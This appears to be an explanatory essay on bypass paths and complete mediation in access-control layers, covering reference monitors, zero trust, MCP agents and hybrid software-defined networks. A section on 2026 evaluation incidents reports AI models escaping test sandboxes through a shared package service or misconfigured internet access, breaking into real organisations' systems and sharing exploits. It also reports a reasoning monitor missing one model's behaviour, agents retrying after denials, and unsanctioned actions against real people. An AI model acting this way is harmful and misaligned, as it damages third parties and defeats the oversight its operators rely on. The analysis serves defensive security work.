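# Bypass paths and incomplete mediation in policy layers that control networked systems

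## Policy layers, reference monitors and complete mediation

A policy layer is a central component that uses rules to decide whether actions by users, programs or machines may go ahead. Companies put policy layers in front of databases and cloud services. Network operators use them to steer and block traffic, and developers now place them between AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools) and the resources those agents can access. With a policy layer, people can write the rules once and find the record of what happened in one place. But the layer governs only the actions that pass through it, and a working system often has other routes to the same resource.

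A company might keep its staff records in a database and want only the human resources department to read salaries. It could enforce that rule at a gateway in front of the database rather than in every program that uses the database. The gateway is a server that receives each request and passes on only those that the rules permit.

*Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how such a request is handled. Zero trust means that no user or device is trusted merely for being on the company's network. When an employee opens the staff application on a company laptop, a small program on the laptop sends the request to a policy administrator, which forwards it to a policy engine. The engine checks the request against the company's rules and what other systems report about the employee and the laptop, such as missing security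 patches, then grants or denies access. If access is granted, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and the gateway, which then connect and exchange encrypted data. The administrator closes the connection when the work ends or a security alert arrives.

Here, the engine decides whether to allow a request, and the gateway enforces that decision. NIST calls these two roles the policy decision point, which includes both the engine and the administrator, and the policy enforcement point. An enforcement point stops a request or lets it through, and it may be a network switch, a proxy server, an operating system kernel, or the resource itself. Separating the two roles lets a company use one engine, which can run in the cloud, for many gateways.

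The engine can sit almost anywhere, but the gateway's position determines what it covers. NIST compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the terminal is then trusted to the level of that check. A gateway cannot apply further rules to traffic that has already passed it, so NIST advises placing it as close to the resource as possible and keeping the trusted area behind it small. A gateway at the edge of a whole data centre may let someone authorised to use one database see others that they have no right to use.

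NIST also requires that nobody be able to reach a resource without going through an enforcement point, with exceptions such as the servers that translate network names into addresses. The gateway cannot meet this requirement by itself, because it depends on the surrounding network. Suppose a reporting script older than the gateway still logs in to the staff database directly, using a password saved in a file years ago. That script has a bypass path, which is a route by which an action can reach a resource without crossing an enforcement point, whether or not anyone intended the route to exist.

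### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances and some with none. Its defences were good at keeping outsiders out. Anderson (1972), reporting for an expert panel in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the unsolved problem as the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. Defences against outsiders don't stop such a user, so the system has to control what each running program is allowed to access.

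Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (data, another program or a device). The rules form a table, which Anderson took from a paper published the same year by G. S. Graham and Peter Denning. Each subject has a row, each object has a column, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, such as read it or write to it. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it, but most people now use the first term for both.

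Anderson set three requirements on the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone able to alter it can switch the protection off. Every reference must invoke it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases or that programs always invoke it. Attempts to break in are no substitute for that analysis. A team of hired attackers that finds a hole has shown that there is a hole, while a team that finds none leaves the security of the system, in Anderson's word, "unknown". (No team that Anderson knew of had yet failed.)

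Anderson justified the second requirement by arguing that if designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Each exemption therefore adds to the code that people have to trust. By this reasoning, the old reporting script and the file that holds its password are now part of the company's security apparatus, and probably nobody has examined either.

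Anderson illustrated this point with the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference check. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of GCOS III ran in a privileged state in which the hardware suspended the check. If GCOS III itself is treated as the checker, then the checker has between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

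Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that an operating system needs to reach all of memory to do its job, and that the protection hardware of the time was too crude to grant it less than full access. On most machines, a service routine also could not identify the program that had called it, so it could not check a request against the caller's rights. Designers therefore ran the operating system as a single privileged block, which was efficient but gave an attacker many places to try.

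One of Anderson's milder cases resembles the staff database. A system that only answers queries could be secure even on existing machines, provided that it checked every reference to the data and that its users had access to nothing but the query system. The second condition depends on what other facilities the users have, so building the checker carefully cannot satisfy it. Even if both conditions held, a dishonest programmer could have planted a way in. The concept also assumes that the system reliably identifies all its users, that someone guards the machines, and that the lines between users and system are secure.

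### Complete mediation and the principles around it

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the second requirement its lasting name, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is one of their eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They considered it the main support of any protection system.

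Complete mediation covers the whole life of a system, including start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A gateway that checks every request during working hours does not meet the principle if maintenance staff connect directly to the database at night. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, because checking authority is useless if the name on the request may be false.

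The rule about stored results is the part of complete mediation that people most often neglect. Checks take time, so designers like to save a result and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such proposals "examined skeptically", and demanded that the system update every remembered result whenever someone's authority changes. If an employee leaves human resources at noon but the connection that the gateway opened that morning stays up until six, the employee can read salaries all afternoon even though the gateway is working as designed. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that cutting off a person in the middle of a task may do real damage. NIST asks for less than a fresh check on every access. It has systems grant access by the session, accepts an evaluation made "sometime recently", and asks for continual re-evaluation while the session lasts. The longer the interval between re-evaluations,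 the longer an outdated permission can remain in use.

The principle of fail-safe defaults bases access on explicit permission, so a request that no rule mentions is refused. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind Anderson's report. They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains, and administrators fix it, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and nobody complains. A gateway that cannot reach the policy engine can also fail closed by refusing requests, although this stops legitimate work. Neither protection covers a direct route that bypasses the gateway, because requests on that route never meet the gateway's default and are in effect allowed.

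Least privilege means that every program and user should have the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. It limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs that investigators must audit when someone misuses a privilege. For example, if a gateway and forty scripts all hold a database password, investigators looking for a bypass path must check forty-one places instead of only the gateway.

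Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They also observed that errors that open improper access paths persist because ordinary use does not include attempts at improper access, so nobody notices them. They therefore wanted mechanisms simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

### Controllers and switches, models and tools

In a traditional network each router and switch runs its own control software, and operators configure the devices one at a time. A software-defined network (SDN) moves the control logic out of the devices and into a program called the controller, which may run on several machines. Each switch keeps one or more tables of flow rules, as Kreutz, Ramos and colleagues explain in *Software-Defined Networking* (2014). A rule has a pattern, which matches packets by their header values, and an action, which may forward the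 packets through a certain port, drop them, rewrite part of the header or send them to the controller. The operator expresses a policy, such as barring visitors' laptops from the payroll server, in an application that runs on top of the controller. The controller turns the policy into flow rules and installs them through a standard interface, most famously OpenFlow, and the switches enforce them. *Ethane*, by Casado, Freedman and colleagues, describes a forerunner of SDN with one policy for the whole network and a central controller that admitted and routed each flow. It ran for four months with over 300 connected machines. The controller cannot enforce policy on a switch that doesn't take its rules. In a partly upgraded network, such switches go on forwarding packets by the older protocols.

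AI agents divide the work in a similar way. The language model only produces output, and a surrounding program, the runtime, acts on it. When the output contains a tool call (a structured request to run a named function with given arguments), the runtime has the function run and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). In the current version, from July 2026, the application that contains the agent is called the host. The host runs one client for each server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). Each server is a program that provides access to a resource such as files, a database or an outside service.

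In the staff database example, the client requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and argument formats. The model picks a function that looks up an employee and supplies a staff number. The client sends the call, the server queries the database and returns the record, and the host passes it to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must implement access controls, and a human should always be able to deny a call. The protocol has no sessions, so a server that must keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, hands out an identifier for the model to send back. If the server authenticates its callers, it should treat the identifier as a mere name and check the caller's authority against it on every call, which is a form of complete mediation. The identifier is then not a capability, which in Saltzer and Schroeder's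 terms is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object.

All of that concerns calls that go to the server. An agent that also has a command line and can read the file with the old database password can reach the database without going through the server.

### A wrong rule, a broken checker, a missing check

Salaries can leak from the staff database in three ways that look alike from outside. First, the rule may be wrong. If someone wrote "managers" but meant managers in human resources, the gateway gives the data to the wrong people. Such errors are common, and Kreutz and colleagues mention more than 1,000 configuration errors that researchers had observed in routers running BGP, the protocol that Internet networks use to exchange routes. Second, the rule may be right but the checker broken, because a flaw in the gateway lets a malformed request through or an intruder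 has changed its code. Third, the action may never reach the checker, as with the reporting script.

Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor do not protect against a wrong rule, because a monitor that meets all three will still enforce the rule as written. Requiring the monitor to be tamper-proof and small guards against a broken checker. Only the requirement that every reference invoke the monitor addresses missing checks.

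The failures also leave different traces. A wrong rule leaves an approval in the policy engine's log, where a reviewer can find it. A tester can often expose a broken checker by sending requests that it should refuse. The reporting script leaves nothing in the engine's log, so a reviewer who reads the whole log will find every decision correct. Better rules or a better gateway will not help until someone finds the script's route to the database and either closes it or puts a check on it.

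## What a policy layer can guarantee while direct paths remain

To find the reporting script, someone has to list every route to the staff database, and a graph is the natural form for that list. Its nodes are the subjects (including AI agents), the protected resources, the enforcement points, and anything in between that can pass a request along, such as a file server or a shared service. An arrow from A to B means that A can send B a request that B will act on, even if A never does. A password that nobody has used for years therefore still adds an arrow.

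### The graph test

Mediation is complete if deleting every enforcement point from the graph, along with the arrows into and out of it, leaves no path from any subject to any protected resource. Any such path that remains is a bypass path.

In the staff database example, deleting the gateway cuts off the employees' laptops, because their only route ran through it. The reporting script still has its saved password, so its arrow to the database remains. Anyone who can edit the script or read the file that holds the password also has a path. The company can remove the arrow by changing the database password so that only the gateway has it, or it can put an enforcement point on the arrow.

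A vertex cut is a set of nodes whose removal separates two parts of a graph. Software can search for such cuts, so the graph also helps people decide where to put checks. King, Jha and colleagues did this for single Java programs in *Automating Security Mediation Placement* (2010). In their graph, each vertex cut corresponds to a set of places where a programmer could insert checks that satisfy the security policy, and their software suggested the smallest cuts. It handled programs of 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds and reduced the number of places a programmer had to consider by 90%. Its suggestions resembled those of experts 80% of the time. According to *Directed Multicut with linearly ordered terminals* (2014), other researchers have turned the placing of checks across a distributed system into a similar problem, in which the smallest cut is the least intervention that mediates every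 illegal flow of information.

All of this assumes that the graph is correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, allow for errors in the graph. Their agents work through graphical interfaces, command lines, scripts, MCP servers and APIs (interfaces through which programs call one another). Zhu and Wang require every path from a registered entry to a "durable sink", the place where an action takes lasting effect, to cross an enforcement node. A program can verify that the graph meets this requirement. They treat the match between the graph and the running system as a separate assumption, so that nobody mistakes a proof over an incomplete graph for evidence about the deployed system. For example, suppose an agent may grant read access to only one code repository, and a guarded dialog box enforces the limit. If a command-line instruction changes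 the same permissions through an unregistered handler, the graph omits that path and the test still passes.

Zhu and Wang's reference set-up registers 12 kinds of effect, five interfaces and 60 routes, and their coverage tests rejected all 24 deliberately damaged versions. That is decent evidence that software can catch a gap in an inventory, but they state that their method does not discover routes that were never entered in it. They also tie each proof to one version of the inventory, which is sensible because a new tool or password can add a path the day after the check.

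When the test fails, a working gateway can still guarantee that every request crossing it obeys the rules. It cannot guarantee what the company wanted, that nobody outside human resources reads a salary, because that holds only if the gateway is a cut. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the same limit for a scheme in which a high-risk AI action needs a permit, called an execution grant. A specification can require any component that follows it to act only on a valid grant. It cannot ensure that every path capable of producing the effect requires a grant, because that depends on how people have built and connected the whole system. An agent might reach an administrative interface that has no check, use a different tool, hold its own credential, or call a component that does not check grants.

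### Coverage, and the subject that tries again

Coverage, the share of routes that have an enforcement point on them, is an incomplete measure of progress, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose subjects make 1,000 requests, of which 10 (1%) are forbidden. Enforcement points cover 95% of the routes and block every forbidden request on them. If subjects choose their routes without regard to the rules, each forbidden request has a 5% chance of taking a direct route, and on average 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 forbidden requests get through.

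Now suppose that a subject tries again after a refusal and finds a direct route with probability *r*. A forbidden request succeeds on the first try with probability 0.05, and an enforcement point blocks it with probability 0.95. The expected number that get through is therefore 10 × (0.05 + 0.95*r*). The table gives the results for this coverage and for better coverage.

| Chance *r* that a refused subject finds a direct route | Forbidden requests that succeed, 95% of routes covered | Forbidden requests that succeed, 99% of routes covered |
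|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Going from 95% to 99% means closing four out of every five open routes. Against subjects who never try again, this cuts the leaks by four fifths. At *r* = 0.2 it cuts them by about an eighth, and at *r* = 1 it achieves nothing. (Closing routes should also lower *r*, because fewer are left to find. How much it lowers *r* depends on whether the company closed the obvious ones.)

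Retrying alone can produce a high *r*. If a refused subject makes ten more attempts and picks a route at random each time, the chance that at least one of them is direct is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.4. About 4.3 of the 10 forbidden requests then get through. A subject that remembers which routes failed will do better, and subjects that share what they find will do better still.

Coverage describes what happens to requests whose routes don't depend on the rules. A subject looking for a way in needs only one open path and will keep looking after a refusal. For that subject, the useful questions are whether any open path exists, which the graph test checks, and how hard that path is to find.

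AI agents try again after a denial. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under restrictions derived from NIST's guidance, and the agents were blocked at least once in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials in which the agent hit the block on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for trials in which it lacked a system privilege. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment controls for AI agents, the policy at the fifth level refused every transfer. Models made 9,385 attempts across the 4,960 evaluations in which they requested a transfer, or nearly two per evaluation.

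Neither result measures *r*. Calling the same payment tool twice shows persistence, but it isn't a search for another route, and the policy refused all 9,385 attempts. Repeated attempts do no harm when the checkpoint is the only way through. But the figures do undermine the assumption behind the 0.5 in the table, that a refused subject gives up.

### What a partial layer is good for

A partial layer is still useful. In the example, 10 forbidden requests would succeed without the layer and 0.5 succeed with it, as long as nobody looks for another route. Many forbidden requests are accidents, such as when an employee opens the wrong report, a script runs with last year's settings, or an agent misreads its instructions and tries to delete the wrong records. A subject that makes a mistake has no particular reason to leave its normal route.

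A partial layer also logs the requests that reach it and the reasons for its decisions. At levels two to four of *APort Vault*, the models made 25,640 transfer calls and the policy denied 187 of them. Of the denied calls, 148 named a recipient who was not on the approved list, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 exceeded a limit, and 9 lacked an audit code. An operator can use such a log to see which rules matter in practice and which ones hinder legitimate use.

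The best argument for a partial layer is probably that it can be extended one piece at a time, with a full guarantee for each piece. The graph test works for a single subject and a single resource as well as for the whole graph. If the company changes the password on its payroll archive so that only the gateway holds it, mediation of the archive is complete as soon as the change takes effect, even though the staff database still has a reporting script attached. Network operators can do the same port by port through waypoint enforcement, which guarantees that traffic to or from a chosen port crosses at least one controlled switch. A list of the resources that pass the test, and of the paths that remain for the others, would be a more useful description of such a layer than "95% covered".

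In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) studied a design in which AI agents only propose actions, and a central service checks each proposal against the current rules before carrying it out. Salas recommends centralising wherever every path can lead to that service. Where some agents have to hold local credentials or work offline, Salas recommends that the operator put local gateways on those paths and give them as little authority as the work allows.

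Salas tested three such gateways, each working from a stored copy of the rules. Under normal conditions they carried out 60 actions, none of them stale, premature or duplicated. When a gateway's clock was off by more than the design allowed, the gateway acted on a new rule about 26 milliseconds before the rule took effect. When the cluster that coordinated the gateways lost its majority, the gateways stayed safe but took 545 milliseconds to recover, which exceeded the 500-millisecond limit. A local gateway is much better than a direct path, but it can fail in ways that a single central service cannot.

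### What the log leaves out

The reporting script leaves no trace in the policy engine's log, and Salas measured how much a ledger can miss this way. When every action went through the central service, its ledger held 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 effects. Salas then gave some processes direct credentials to the outside system, and they produced eight more effects. The outside system now recorded 26 effects, but the ledger still held 18 commands and would have passed any test of completeness or consistency run on the ledger alone.

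In a further run, a program compared the ledger with a journal that the outside system kept independently. It flagged all eight direct effects, each within 131 milliseconds, and raised no false alarms in the fully mediated run. But the effects had already happened, and the comparison could not reverse them. Salas had also made sure that the journal was complete, and ran everything on one machine. In a real company the journal may have gaps, and the comparison would miss any effect absent from both records.

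For the staff database, the equivalent is its own list of connections. A reviewer who compares that list with the gateway's log would see the reporting script at once, but only if the database keeps such a list and the script's owner can't edit it.

### Services that act for others

A service that is authorized to use a resource can itself be a bypass path if it takes requests from others. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

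The operating system correctly found that the compiler had permission for the request, but nothing checked whether the user did. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one it was using. The compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler a new permission. Discovering the problem would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

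Something similar can happen at the staff database. Suppose a reporting service has its own account, is allowed to read salaries, and always goes through the gateway. It sends charts to any manager who asks. If the graph treats the service as the subject, the test passes because the path crosses the gateway. But if the manager is the subject and the service is only a node on the path, no enforcement point on that path has checked the manager's authority. The gateway logs every read as permitted because the service's account is allowed to make it.

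Tymshare's repair was a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to have the user pass the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and gives permission to write to it, so the compiler would never need its own authority for the user's file. A company can also have the reporting service itself check each manager, but the service then becomes an enforcement point and must meet Anderson's requirements.

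### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In such a test, a model tries to break into a simulated target from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models the company was testing reached the internet through a shared package service, which had internet access so that it could download software for the sandboxes. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

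The sandboxes had no direct path to the internet, but they could reach the package service, which did. The package service was a deputy in Hardy's sense because it had authority that its callers lacked. The models had to exploit flaws to use it, so this was also a case of a broken checker. Agents shared what they had found with other agents, which raised *r* for those agents. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security response in early July did not know how significant it was. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July.

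OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave an outside partner's test environment open internet access, although Anthropic's prompts described the environment as offline. Three Anthropic models used that access to get into the systems of three real organisations.

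Nobody had to break anything to get out of that environment, which is the plainest example here of a missing check. Such a path can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the three incidents, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to review the incidents, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, with the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

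Unlike Salas's ledger, Anthropic's records contained the evidence. But the company believed the environment was sealed, so it had no reason to look, and about seven months passed between the January run and its discovery.

Both companies announced changes. OpenAI is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and has built network controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. In graph terms, every path out should cross at least two enforcement points that do not fail together. OpenAI also continuously attacks these boundaries with its own models, and it requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests and training runs that involve both tools and its more capable models.

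Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and staff verify the isolation before each evaluation. A classifier blocks attempts to leave the environment before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to similar rules. It extended these measures in stages. It moved high-risk internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and resumed most training, but kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them.

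Isolation has to come first in such a plan, because monitoring can fail in its own way. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. (The monitors that block actions live caught such behaviour reliably.)

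According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, testers gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and no agent escaped its sandbox. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Closing bypass paths would not have prevented this, because the agents used a route that the testers had opened on purpose. The permission was too broad, and nothing on the route limited what the agents could do with it.

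AISI's general security monitoring spotted unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding finer network controls to these tests, as well as real-time monitoring that can block actions. Testers used to grant internet access by default and will now have to justify it each time.

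## Traffic the controller cannot govern in a partly upgraded network

In a software-defined network (SDN), switches enforce the rules they receive from the controller, but in many networks only some switches take these rules. In a hybrid SDN, the controller governs only some devices or some traffic, and the rest follows traditional protocols. Two machines in such a network can exchange packets along a route where no switch has ever received a rule from the controller.

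### Why networks stay mixed

Cost is the obvious reason networks are only partly upgraded. In their survey *Hybrid SDN Evolution*, Khorsandroo, Gallego Sánchez and colleagues (2021) point out that organisations with a smoothly running network are reluctant to buy new equipment and retrain their staff, and that the changeover can interrupt service and breach agreements with customers. Huang, Cheng and colleagues note in *A Survey of Deployment Solutions and Optimization Strategies for Hybrid SDN Networks* that companies also have to hire people who can program the new network.

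Some reasons to upgrade only part of a network would remain even if the new switches were free. A flow rule takes up to 773 bits in recent versions of OpenFlow, whereas an ordinary Ethernet forwarding entry takes 60. Flow rules also need expensive, power-hungry memory, so an operator may want to save them for traffic that needs fine control. And a network that depends wholly on a controller is vulnerable if the controller fails. Vissicchio, Vanbever and Bonaventure (2014), in *Opportunities and Research Challenges of Hybrid Software Defined Networks*, concluded that full deployment would be difficult in the short term and possibly inconvenient even later. Rojas, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Solutions for hybrid SDN*, also doubt that hybrid networks are only a step toward full SDN.

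Large, wealthy operators have also upgraded gradually. The American telecoms company AT&T had put programmable devices in 65% of its wide-area network by 2018 and planned to reach 75% by 2020, according to *RetroFlow* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2019).

### Four ways to divide the work

Vissicchio and colleagues sorted hybrid networks into four models, which Huang and colleagues describe one by one.

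| Model | What the controller governs | What traditional protocols do |
|---|---|---|
| Topology-based | Every switch in certain zones | Run the switches in the other zones |
| Service-based | Certain services, such as load balancing | Provide other services, such as private tunnels between sites |
| Class-based | Certain classes of traffic, across the devices | Forward the remaining classes on the same devices |
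| Integrated | Forwarding in the whole network | Carry the controller's decisions into the tables of the old switches |

Google, for example, divides control of its network by location. A controller manages the links between its data centres, while traditional protocols route traffic inside each one. Division by class usually relies on the VLAN tag, a label in the packet that assigns it to one of several virtual networks sharing the same cables. According to *SDN Partitioning* (2016), the controller in a typical hybrid handles prioritised traffic and OSPF handles everything else. OSPF is a protocol by which routers tell one another about their links, so that each can compute the shortest routes. This arrangement suits performance better than access control, because traffic from untrusted devices, such as visitors' laptops, is not normally prioritised and so the controller does not handle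 it.

Integrated control can still leave a gap. *SDN Partitioning* proposes a partial form of it, in which controlled switches sit on the borders between groups of old routers. OSPF updates have to cross those borders, so the controller can steer traffic between groups by changing the routing information each group receives about the others. Because OSPF chooses routes by destination, regardless of sender, the controller can move all traffic for the payroll server onto another path, but it can't use these updates to make an old router drop visitors' packets and forward accountants' packets.

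Khorsandroo and colleagues also describe software that an operator can install on an old device to make it accept flow rules. Where this is possible, the controller can govern traffic through that device.

### One packet between two old switches

Suppose an office has three switches in a row, A, B and C, and only C takes rules from the controller. A visitor's laptop is plugged into A and the payroll server into B. The operator has written a rule that bars visitors' laptops from the payroll server, and the controller has installed it on C.

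The laptop has the server's network address but needs its hardware address, so it broadcasts a request for it. Switches A and B each copy the broadcast out of all their other ports, so it reaches both the server and C. If C passes it on to the controller, the controller now has evidence that the laptop exists. Meanwhile the server replies. B and A each recorded the port on which the laptop's broadcast arrived, so they send the reply back through that port and record the port that leads to the server.

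The laptop sends its first real packet to switch A, which looks up the server's hardware address in its own table and forwards the packet to switch B. B does the same and delivers it to the server. Neither switch has a flow table or a connection to the controller. The rule on C is correct and active, but the packet never reaches C. If the laptop had been plugged into C, the rule would have blocked the packet.

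Under the graph test, mediation of the server is incomplete because deleting C leaves a path from the laptop to the server.

How much traffic escapes control depends on where the controlled switches are as well as how many there are. In a network of ten office switches with equal numbers of ports, all joined by one central switch, upgrading one office switch lets the controller govern traffic between about 19% of pairs of ports (1 − 0.9²), those with at least one port on the upgraded switch. Upgrading the central switch instead covers about 90%. The remaining 10% are pairs on the same office switch, which could easily include a visitor's laptop and a payroll computer at neighboring desks.

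Many old switches can filter traffic with an access control list, a set of instructions on one interface (a port where packets enter or leave) to drop packets from certain addresses. But an administrator has to configure the list on each switch, and changing the policy at the controller doesn't update it.

### A hybrid switch and the class it hands over

Now suppose the company replaces A and B with hybrid switches, which have both a flow table and traditional forwarding. The operator puts the office computers in VLAN 10, under detailed flow rules, and leaves visitors in VLAN 20 to traditional forwarding.

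The laptop's packet arrives at A tagged for VLAN 20, and A checks it against the rules in its flow table. One rule matches everything in VLAN 20 and outputs it to NORMAL, OpenFlow's name for the switch's traditional forwarding. The packet then travels as before. A finds the server's hardware address in its old table and sends the packet to B, where a matching rule also outputs it to NORMAL.

This time the packet did match a rule from the controller, but the rule covered a whole class of traffic and contained nothing about laptops or payroll. The operator can solve this by adding one higher-priority rule that drops packets from VLAN 20 to the payroll server, so that the switch applies it before the handover. This fix fails on a switch that sorts packets by VLAN before it checks the flow table, because the visitors' packets never reach the table. The operator then has to move the visitors to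 a VLAN that the controller governs.

An inventory that lists A and B only as "controlled" would therefore pass the graph test when it should fail. A hybrid switch can enforce policy on one class of traffic and merely forward another, so each class needs its own graph.

### Ethane and the switches it left alone

Casado and colleagues accepted this gap from the start when they designed Ethane, the forerunner of SDN. Its predecessor, SANE, had required a company to replace all its network equipment and change every machine attached to it, which few companies would do. Ethane switches could work beside ordinary Ethernet switches, and Casado and colleagues wrote that the network became more manageable and more secure with each ordinary switch that was replaced. At Stanford they installed 19 Ethane switches, 11 wired and 8 wireless. *Rethinking Enterprise Network Control* (Casado, Freedman and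 colleagues, 2009) describes a second, later network in a small business with about 30 machines.

Casado and colleagues criticised security appliances that work only at choke points, because they cannot manage traffic that flows around them, whether by accident or malice. A partly converted Ethane network has the same weakness at its old switches. If several machines connect through an old switch to a single Ethane port, they can talk to one another without their packets reaching an Ethane switch. One machine can also impersonate another, because Ethane uses the port to help identify a packet's sender. Casado and colleagues suggested allowing only one machine per port or, in larger networks, having each machine authenticate itself and encrypt its link.

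Converting the whole network to Ethane would not have closed every bypass route. If A may talk to B, and B to C, then B can relay messages from A to C even though the policy forbids A to reach C directly. Ethane checks the two ends of each connection, so it allows both. Casado and colleagues thought a remedy would probably require changes to the machines' operating systems. The relay is another case of a service acting for others, which is hard to detect at a network switch.

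### What is missing from the controller's view

Each Ethane switch reported its links to the controller every 15 seconds and whenever they changed. The controller also logged which user and which machine were at which port, so an operator with a recording of the traffic could later work out who had sent a given packet. Traffic between two old switches produces none of these records and is missing from the flow counts. A machine that exchanges traffic only with its neighbours may never appear in the log.

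The controller's map of the cables is less reliable too. *HybNET*, a manager for mixed networks built by Lu, Arora and colleagues, needed full knowledge of the physical layout, which had to come from the administrator or a discovery service. The controller also learns the status of old links late. Rojas and colleagues explain that it can ask its own switches directly about their links, but the status of an old link has to pass through a controlled switch first.

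These omissions can harm even the traffic that the controller does govern. Suppose the controller has C send packets for a server to an old router, assuming the router has a direct link to the server. If that link fails and the router's own protocol picks C as the next step towards the server, the packets go back and forth until they reach their hop limit. Huang and colleagues trace such loops, and "black holes" where packets vanish, to control domains that are isolated from one another. In *Safe Update of Hybrid SDN Networks* (2013), Vissicchio, Vanbever and colleagues wrote that these anomalies "ultimately defeat the purpose of deploying SDN", though they also devised ways to avoid them.

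### When somebody adds a cable

Coverage that is complete when installed can be incomplete a week later. *Auto-Configuration of ACL Policy in Case of Topology Change in Hybrid SDN* (Amin, Shah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a company that has two sites, each with a front office and a data centre. The offices may communicate with each other, but only a site's own office may reach its data centre. Four old routers, R1 to R4, and one OpenFlow router, f1, connect everything.

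| Place | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Front office | R1 | R4 |
| Data centre | R2 | R3 |

At first, packets from office A to data centre B travel through R1, f1 and R4 to R3. An access control list on the interface where R3 receives packets from R4 drops them, as the policy requires.

Then an administrator adds a link between R2 and R3, perhaps to make the network more robust. Packets from office A can now reach R3 through R1 and R2. They arrive at a new interface that has no access list, so R3 delivers them to data centre B. The old list is still in place and correct. The new route also avoids f1, the only device in the network that takes flow rules. Nobody has changed the policy or broken a device, and Amin and colleagues warn that such a violation may go unnoticed for a long time.

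The obvious repair causes a different problem. If the administrator blocks the two offices' packets at the ends of the new link, and the link between f1 and R4 later fails, office A can no longer reach office B. The network has a working route between them through R2 and R3, and the policy permits the traffic, but the new lists drop it. Amin and colleagues would put the rule on the interfaces of R3 that face data centre B. There it catches forbidden packets whichever way they came and leaves the traffic between the offices alone. (This is NIST's advice to put the gateway close to the resource, applied to a router.)

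Auto-PDTC is a program at the controller that looks for such changes and corrects the rules. It represents the network-wide policy as triples of source, permission and destination, for example that office A may not reach data centre B. It translates each triple into local rules with six fields: the router, the source addresses, the port where the packet arrives, the policy, the ports the packet may leave through, and the ports it may not.

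Auto-PDTC gathers link information at regular intervals, directly from the OpenFlow switches and through remote logs from the old ones, and builds a graph in which devices are nodes and links are edges. It compares each graph with the previous one by computing an edit distance:

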